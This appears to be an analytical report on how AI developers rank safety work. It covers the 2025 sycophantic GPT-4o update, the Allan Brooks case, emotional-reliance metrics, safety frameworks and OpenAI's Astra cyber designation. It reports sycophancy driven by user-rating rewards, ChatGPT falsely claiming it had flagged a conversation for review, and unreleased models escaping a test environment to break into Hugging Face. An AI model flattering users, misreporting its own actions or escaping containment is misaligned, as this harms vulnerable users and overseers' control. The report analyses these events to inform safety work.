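OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, called emotional engagement "rare in real-world usage". This fairly described the classifiers' results, but the classifiers were designed to detect emotional signs rather than requests for advice. A person who calmly asked whether to accept a divorce settlement might not have triggered them. The focus on voice would also have missed people who confided in ChatGPT only by typing. In March 2025, OpenAI knew much more about attachment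 to ChatGPT than about how many people were using it to make decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. It usually developed several changes separately, then combined them in one model. The update it finished releasing on 25 April combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

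One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone wants to resign by sending an angry email tonight. A cautious answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the cautious answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Training then makes flattering answers more common, even though they score lower on the main signal.

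Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, encouraged their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. These faults might only irritate someone who wants an opinion on a poem, but they are dangerous for someone deciding whether to leave a job or a partner.

OpenAI's test results before release mostly looked good. The company did not require new models to pass a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. It had also not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. Some experienced employees who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy.

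In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model trained to win approval would probably get good ratings, so sycophancy could even look like an improvement in the tests.

OpenAI had good test results but doubts from its testers, and it released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, because a vague feeling that something is off is weak evidence, and testers probably have similar feelings about many updates that turn out well. But the testers were the only people in the process whose job was to judge how the model behaved in conversation, and OpenAI had no rule for what to do when they disagreed with the test results.

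By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI then promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would consider hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good.
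- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would improve its tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

The first promise addressed the failure most directly because it gave testers' doubts a formal role in the decision. OpenAI would still determine how serious a doubt had to be to affect that decision.

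OpenAI made the statement about personal advice at the end of the same post. It gave no figures for this use, and its later study found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. It said it cared because so many people were depending on a single system for guidance. Sycophancy had also shown that a general fault in the model could do particular harm when people asked for personal advice. OpenAI therefore based its change in priorities on how the model might affect people, as well as how many wanted advice.

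### Allan Brooks and the limits of the rollback

In May 2025, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, a man named Allan Brooks had a delusional episode that lasted nearly a month. ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that messages from his future self proved he could not die. It urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

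In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. The transcripts ran to more than a million words, longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This suggests that the company had the means to detect an episode like this one, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was running those tools on the conversation at the time.

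When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely claimed that it had done so, and later that "multiple critical flags" had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering to send the transcripts. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. When he objected, he received a general message about hallucination and a suggestion that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried again with more detail and files of excerpts, but still saw no sign that anyone had read his reports.

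Adler recommends that companies test whether their chatbots describe their own abilities honestly, and that they staff support teams to deal with users in crisis. He accepts that this would be expensive for a company that gets as many messages as OpenAI. But complaints like Brooks's can reveal harm that usage analysis misses.

One extreme case cannot show how often such episodes happen or how Brooks would have fared without ChatGPT. But if an episode this serious could develop after the rollback, OpenAI had removed one unusually sycophantic version without fixing the underlying problem.

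### What OpenAI changed by October 2025

In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days, including parental controls and a system to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company prepared that update. The work focused on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. For each, staff first defined the possible harms and began to measure them with tests, user research and data from real conversations. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then retrained the model, changed the product, and measured the results.

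More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with this work. Some wrote ideal answers for the model to learn from, and others rated its answers or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad model behaviour. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone has become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. When a user said they preferred talking to AI over real people, for example, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be friendly but encourage contact with others.

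The company published estimates of how common these problems were and how much the model had improved:

| Area | Prevalence among weekly users | Prevalence among messages | Fall in inadequate responses in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in undesired responses to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
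| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT already had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. At that size, 0.15% is 600,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change considerably as its methods improved. The same person can also appear in more than one row.

OpenAI's main claim was that 65–80% fewer responses fell short of its standards. The comparison was with the August version of GPT-5, not with GPT-4o, which had caused so much concern in the spring. OpenAI also gave the reductions without the underlying rates. A 65% reduction could mean inadequate responses dropped from 20% to 7% of these conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%, and the second would leave far fewer people at risk.

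Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o by rating more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the new model. Their ratings are better evidence than an automated grader's score, although the clinicians were working with OpenAI and any two of them agreed about a response 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had judged at random. A doctor might reasonably disagree with OpenAI about whether some of the responses were good or bad.

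The automated tests showed much larger gains. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. But OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A replacement model would probably score better on such cases even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere. The score on an older test of suicidal intent, which OpenAI had not created for this update, rose only from 87.4% to 93.3%.

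All these figures measure whether ChatGPT gave the kind of answer that OpenAI and its advisers wanted, so an answer that suggests a crisis line can meet the standard even if the person never calls. OpenAI did not report whether people in distress contacted a friend, saw a doctor or felt better.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The GPT-4o system card had listed emotional reliance as a subject for further study more than a year earlier. OpenAI had now defined the risk and measured it. It did not say what score on these tests would stop a release.

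The new priority was narrower than the one OpenAI had described in May. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage may not be psychotic, suicidal or attached to ChatGPT, so none of the three areas would cover a bad answer. OpenAI revised its Model Spec to say that models should respect users' relationships with other people, which is relevant to such questions. But its published measurements covered emergencies and dependence, which are easier to define than bad advice. There is still no comparable figure for how often ChatGPT gives ordinary users poor personal advice.

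### The retirement of GPT-4o

While OpenAI was making ChatGPT more cautious, some users wanted GPT-4o back. The company had withdrawn the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying customers after the #Keep4o protests. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. One Japanese user described GPT-4o as "like a friend of my heart" and wrote that they had cried all morning.

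Attachment to GPT-4o was only part of the reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* analysed 1,482 posts and found that 27% (402) expressed some kind of relationship with the model. Other people had built their work around GPT-4o and lost access without notice, thought that paying customers should be able to choose their tools, or found GPT-5 less creative.

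The new routing system caused another dispute in September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might switch to a different model mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional. The switch applied to individual messages, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. People who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore be switched to another model when they most wanted the familiar one.

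OpenAI had a reasonable case for this, since it believed the other models handled such conversations more safely. But someone in distress may feel rejected when ChatGPT's manner suddenly changes. Removing GPT-4o was most likely to hurt the users most attached to it, who were also the people OpenAI most wanted to protect from emotional reliance.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as creative work to a new one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is similar to the 0.15% of weekly users who had shown signs of heightened attachment, although there is no way to know how many people were in both groups. Low use was a good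 commercial reason to retire the model, but it did not show that retiring it would be harmless.

OpenAI gave people two weeks' notice of the second withdrawal, unlike the first. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but most people who had used it for company probably knew it only through ChatGPT.

### Did newer models respond better?

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger outside evaluation in August 2026. It wrote profiles of 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical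 experts.

Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the conversations, depending on the model, while GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in 69–82%. The newer models almost never encouraged or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely to direct people to human help.

Transluce simulated users so that it could give each model the same user and compare the results, which would be impossible with real people and unethical with people in crisis. Its findings, from tests that OpenAI did not write, support OpenAI's claim that its models had improved. They do not show which of OpenAI's changes caused the improvement. Models from other developers improved too, so some of the improvement may have come from better training methods in general or from industry-wide pressure.

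The percentages also do not apply to ordinary use, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult. A rate of 36% does not mean that a model reinforces delusions in 36% of real conversations with people who have them. The simulated users and judges were also AI systems, although Transluce checked them against human labels and anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, and Transluce published a template of the agreements they signed.

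Transluce tested most models through developers' programming interfaces rather than in the chatbot apps that most people use. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources. But it could not check this for GPT-4o and other older models, which were no longer available in the apps, so ChatGPT's safeguards might have made GPT-4o somewhat safer in 2025 than it appeared in these tests.

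The remaining failures often began with a practical request. A model that responded well to someone who said they wanted to die might still help the same person write a farewell note, or a story that closely resembled their situation. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models are poor at noticing distress in such requests and that "they'll still help with the task". This is a particular problem for general-purpose chatbots, which people mostly use for help with tasks. A safety test that contains only open statements of distress would miss these cases.

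Test results can also depend on the length of the conversation. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that short tests may underestimate the danger of some models and miss that others become more careful as a conversation develops. 404 Media described tests in which the safer models became more cautious over time. The newest GPT model and Claude did best, while Grok and Gemini did worst. Brooks's conversation lasted for weeks, so tests of a few exchanges would be poor evidence of how a newer model would have treated him.

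OpenAI had already tried to deal with risks that develop slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that contained signs of serious danger. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one conversation and asks an apparently innocent question about medicines in the next, ChatGPT can use the note to connect the two. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

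In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Graders rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's summaries of earlier chats at 4.34 out of 5 on average. An incorrect summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal because of a misunderstanding in an earlier chat.

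The summaries covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance, although reliance may be the risk that depends most on a person's history. A single request for comfort is usually harmless, and only the pattern over weeks or months would show that someone had stopped talking to anyone else.

OpenAI was not the only developer whose models needed to change. Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 were in the same range as GPT-4o in Transluce's results, so OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 cannot be the whole reason that models reinforced delusions. Anthropic had been measuring emotional use of Claude through its usage analysis, and both companies contributed data to Transluce's evaluation. By 2026, their newest models were among the safest in the tests that 404 Media described. OpenAI's case is better documented mainly because the company had to explain a public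 failure.

### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a set of protections for younger users while facing several lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company applies these protections automatically if a person gives an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The protections are settings and classifiers within ChatGPT rather than a separate model. Under OpenAI's rules for teenagers, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or suggest that it has feelings.

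The Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

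Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to engage in explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the tester to crisis help in more than a quarter of the mental health cases that called for it. It fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms. Despite the new rules, it still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person.

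These results are compatible with Transluce's, because a chatbot can refuse to encourage suicide and still fail to tell a teenager where to get help. The institute set a high standard for telling teenagers where to get help. Its overall rating is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable for children, so a critic could accept every measurement and disagree with the rating.

The repeated tests are good evidence that the launch did not solve the problems, but weaker evidence that the teen settings made some of them worse, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between rounds. Testers supplied the prompts, so the failure rate does not measure how often real teenagers miss out on a referral. The institute receives money from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, but says it has complete control over what it publishes.

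The institute also tested alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. A parent who has turned on safety notifications would probably expect one if a child mentioned suicide on the first day, though OpenAI may have wanted to avoid frightening parents with false alarms.

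The safeguards also had a gap for teenagers who had registered as adults. Testers used such accounts over many days and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI estimates age partly from patterns of use, and testers may not use ChatGPT as real teenagers do, so the test may not show how well age prediction works in general. However, this does not explain why stating an age directly did not trigger the switch.

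On 30 October, OpenAI announced further changes. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company had strengthened its age prediction to keep checking for new signs that a user was under 18. ChatGPT would also give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and would be able to end a conversation with a user of any age who seemed fixated on violence.

OpenAI also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover violence prevention and other safety issues from July to December 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which measurements it would include. The figure of over 200 referrals is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI gave no earlier total for comparison and no number of users or conversations. Regular reports could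 show whether the improvements of October 2025 have lasted, but only if OpenAI continues to publish figures on emotional reliance and mental health, which it has not promised to do.

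## How can a developer decide which uses get safety work first?

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only after a public failure. To set priorities before something goes wrong, a developer has to compare uses by how many people use the model that way, how often it responds badly, and how much harm a bad response does. Developers' published criteria mostly concern catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and are much vaguer about everyday uses.

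### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI was still using the thresholds in this version, dated April 2025, when it assessed its Astra model in September 2026. It tracks a capability most closely when the risk meets five criteria:

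1. Plausible: someone can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: in at least one plausible scenario, the harm would reach the level defined above.
4. Net new: people could not achieve the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

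Emotional reliance would probably fail the last two criteria. People could already become attached to the companion app Replika in 2021, and reliance usually builds up over weeks or months, which leaves time to intervene. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers less severe harms, but the framework has no criteria for ranking them.

OpenAI changed its list of risks in April 2025. In 2026 it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that document includes a second list that overlaps with the first.

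| Risk | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Still tracked | Three tiers of capability |
| Cyberattacks | Still tracked | Three tiers of capability |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked separately for the first time | Part of "loss of control" |
| AI that acts or copies itself without human direction | Moved to a list for further research | Part of "loss of control", with exploratory tiers |
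| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Moved to the research list | Included, but with threat models still in development |
| Persuasion | Removed | Returned as "harmful manipulation", with no tiers |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not think the risk met the criteria and believed many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It planned to address persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations. It also promised to keep studying how its models affected emotional wellbeing. It finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o ten days after the date on the framework.

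Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories, while others, including Adler, raised concerns. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. In the new version, it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work.

The return of manipulation in 2026 did not bring personal advice into either framework. OpenAI uses the term mainly for influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so a chatbot that flatters someone into leaving a marriage would probably fall outside it. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. The governance framework does have a much lower severity threshold, since it covers a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion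 in losses.

Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks and found that only Google DeepMind's covered all four areas it looked for: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, and AI that carries out AI research. Most of the other developers did not explain why they had left an area out. OpenAI published its criteria, but even it did not explain in detail which ones the excluded risks had failed.

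Anthropic has published the approach that comes closest to covering everyday uses. In April 2025, it described five kinds of harm it considers: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. For each, it asks how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and who they are, how long it would last, how much the AI contributes, and whether Anthropic can do anything about it. Bad advice about a divorce would fit under psychological or economic harm. But Anthropic did not publish weights for these factors, so two employees could apply the approach carefully and still rank the same uses differently.

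Anthropic also revises its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude. It added rules against using agents to break into computer systems in a version that took effect in September 2025. In the same version, it narrowed a broad ban on political content to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters. Revisions can therefore relax rules as well as tighten them. Anthropic has a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks and released its third version in February 2026, according to Stelling and colleagues.

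### How to calculate expected harm

A simple way to compare everyday uses is to estimate how much harm each one causes in a week:

expected harm = conversations × rate of harmful replies × severity

Severity is the average harm done by one harmful reply, on a scale that the developer has to choose.

In an invented example, use A is general how-to advice, such as how to remove a stain, and use B is advice about stopping a prescribed medicine. A has 10 million conversations a week, 1% of them contain a harmful reply, and the severity of each harmful reply is 1. Its expected harm is 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 1, or 100,000 units a week. B has 100,000 conversations a week, 2% of them contain a harmful reply, and the severity is S, so its expected harm is 2,000 × S. B ranks first only if S is greater than 50, meaning a harmful reply about medicine is more than 50 times as bad as a harmful how-to reply.

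Suppose that S is 20. B then causes 40,000 units of harm a week, well below A. But if B's volume doubles every three months while A's stays the same, B needs to grow by a factor of only 2.5 to catch up:

time to overtake = 3 × log₂(100,000 / 40,000) ≈ 4 months

At that point, B would still have only 250,000 conversations a week, one-fortieth of A's volume. A developer that ranked uses by volume alone would hardly have noticed B.

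Safety work also takes time. If the developer needs six months to write tests and retrain the model, it should compare the uses as they will be in six months, when B would cause 160,000 units of harm a week. It should therefore start on B now, even though A still causes more harm. But B might stop growing. If it levelled off at 200,000 conversations, it would cause 80,000 units a week and never overtake A. A developer that doubts the forecast can begin with smaller steps, such as building a classifier and asking doctors to read a sample of replies, and delay the larger ones until it has another month or two of data.

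People are likely to disagree more about severity than about volume, because judging severity depends on values as well as facts. The table shows how B's position depends on S, assuming the same growth as before.

| Severity of B | B's expected harm per week now | Time until B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| 20 | 40,000 | 4 months |
| 40 | 80,000 | 1 month |
| 80 | 160,000 | Already ahead |

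Halving the severity delays the change of ranking by one doubling period, which is three months here. Two doctors who put S at 10 and 40 therefore still agree that B will be ahead within seven months if it keeps growing. If B's volume were constant and their estimates were 30 and 80, the ranking would depend on which doctor was right, and waiting would not resolve the disagreement. A developer with limited access to experts should therefore ask them first about large, stable uses whose ranking would change within the range of reasonable estimates.

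Estimating average severity from a sample can also miss rare disasters. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 harmful replies about medicine have a severity of 1, and the other has a severity of 19,000 because it leads to a death. The average is about 20. But a reviewer who read 300 harmful replies would have a 74% chance of seeing none of the fatal ones, and would then put the severity at 1. B, with 2,000 harmful replies a week, would cause about two deaths a week while appearing fairly harmless. Incident reports are more likely to reveal such cases.

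An error in measured prevalence changes the result by the same factor. If a classifier overstated B's volume sevenfold, B would rank ahead of A at a severity of only 8. For emotional reliance, the developer should instead multiply the number of people affected by the average harm to each over a month or a year.

Some of the harm would have happened without the AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could allow for this in cases of deliberate misuse. Experts first estimate how long amateurs would need to cause large-scale harm without the assistant, and how long they would be willing to keep trying. A red team then measures how long it takes to get past the assistant's safeguards. From these figures, the developer estimates the risk with the assistant and subtracts the risk without it.

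Likewise, if half the people in B would have received equally bad advice from a web forum, the assistant adds only 20,000 units of harm a week. However, nobody can observe what those people would have done, and the developer has an incentive to assume the worst about the alternatives.

A similar problem arises when a developer uses its competitors as the baseline. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them consider the extra risk they added when others had already released dangerous models. If every developer reasoned this way, standards could fall across the industry. OpenAI limits its clause by promising to announce any adjustment under it, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

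### Other ways to rank uses

Many developers use severity thresholds for catastrophic risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published policies, found capability thresholds in nine of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer following this method protects against any harm above a certain level, however rarely it might occur. This makes sense for biological weapons, because there is no record of frequent AI-assisted attacks that a developer could use to calculate how often they happen.

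Common harms below the threshold may never get attention. If the developer in the example considered only harms above 100,000 units per incident, neither A nor B would qualify, although A causes 5.2 million units a year. Lowering the threshold would help only until the list grew too long to be useful. Developers therefore need a separate ranking for everyday uses, with its own staff and budget, or the catastrophic risks will always come first.

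Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for weaknesses in products such as aircraft. They list the ways each part could fail and score every failure, usually from 1 to 10, for its severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three scores. In the invented example, A might score 2 × 9 × 3 = 54 and B might score 6 × 5 × 8 = 240. B scores much higher because a patient may not realise that the advice was wrong, whereas a stain that stays in a shirt is obvious. NVIDIA's framework has a similar formula, which Stelling and colleagues quote as "likelihood x severity x observability".

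Scoring for detection would have been useful before the GPT-4o update, because users tend to reward flattery. But FMEA begins with a list of failures, which will not include a use that nobody has thought of. Even a complete list may soon be out of date, because companies often build products on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that the model can change without the product maker's agreement. Multiplying the scores is also less precise than it looks, since a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4.

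A developer can also give more weight to harm to vulnerable people. Suppose it counts harm to a child five times. If children account for a tenth of B's conversations and none of A's, B's expected harm at a severity of 20 rises from 40,000 to 56,000. B's expected harm would exceed A's if children accounted for more than 37.5% of B's conversations. This weighting reflects a common moral view, and it corrects for averages that hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users whom Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate.

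But to use such weights, the developer must find out who is vulnerable. That may mean inferring a person's age, illness or grief from private conversations, which many people would consider harmful in itself. The inference can also fail, as it did when testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and their accounts stayed on the adult version. A less intrusive option is to weight the use instead of the person. A voluntary survey could estimate what share of a use comes from children, and the developer could then improve the replies for that use for everyone.

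The last method ranks uses by how much harm the developer can prevent. If a team could spend three months reducing either A's harm by 10% or B's by 50%, working on A would prevent 10,000 units a week and working on B would prevent 20,000. The team should therefore choose B, even though A causes more harm. This is probably the best way to assign a team for the next few months, because a team may be able to do little about the largest problem.

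On its own, though, this method favours problems that developers already know how to fix. Emotional reliance would have scored badly in 2024, when OpenAI had no measure of it and thought it needed further study. Nobody could say how much three months of work on it would achieve, partly because nobody had tried. A developer can reduce this bias by setting aside part of its budget for harmful uses it does not yet know how to address, and judging that work by what the developer learns from it.

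Estimating expected harm seems the best starting point for everyday uses, because the developer has to state its assumptions and can see which ones matter. It can then adjust for vulnerable users and choose projects by how much they would achieve. Catastrophic risks need thresholds, because the calculation doesn't work when the rate is unknown and a single case would be intolerable.

### Astra and the use of measured capability

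An unreleased model has no public conversations to count, so a developer can instead set priorities by measuring the model's capabilities and considering what people, or the model itself, might do with them.

OpenAI did this with Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

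On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several operating system flaws to take full control from an ordinary user account.

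The designation required OpenAI to protect against the model during development as well as after release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test set of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also decided to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

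OpenAI acted on a real incident as well as test results. In July, other unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. But the incident must have made the test results harder to dismiss, and OpenAI based one of its new tests on it. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

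OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first public warning about Astra to a formal designation. It took about 14 months to go from a warning about emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card to a standard safety test. Differences in severity and preparation each explain part of this gap. OpenAI already had a written threshold, tests, a group responsible for interpreting the results, and a list of consequences for cyberattacks, but in August 2024 it had none of these for emotional reliance.

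By measuring capabilities, a developer can act before anyone gets hurt. However, measurements cover only abilities that someone has thought to test, and they show only what a model can do, which most people may never ask it to do. OpenAI could have measured how well GPT-4o discussed marriages without learning how many people would ask about theirs. By observing use, a developer can discover something nobody expected and learn how common it is, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

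A developer could use capability tests to decide where to look for new uses. If a new model is much better than the last one at interpreting medical scans, for example, the developer can expect more people to upload their scans and can build a classifier before release to detect these uploads. The developer loses little if few people upload scans.

The Astra case also shows that written criteria can fall behind events. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. The framework also required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many activities involving Astra but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Whether this complied with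 the rule depends on when OpenAI considered the safeguards specified, which outsiders cannot easily check.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to document its new training practices. The posts under OpenAI's *Safety* news from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had therefore designated its first Critical model under rules it had already called insufficient.

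### Do developers use what they learn after release?

The best comparison of what developers have promised is a December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that the developer had not mentioned a practice, and 100% meant that it had committed to the practice to the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

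Developers did particularly badly on learning about new risks:

- Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring for novel risks after release.
- All twelve scored 10% or less on having a process to identify kinds of risk that nobody had previously listed.
- All twelve scored 10% or less on feeding the findings of red-teaming back into their risk models, which are their accounts of how a capability could lead to harm.

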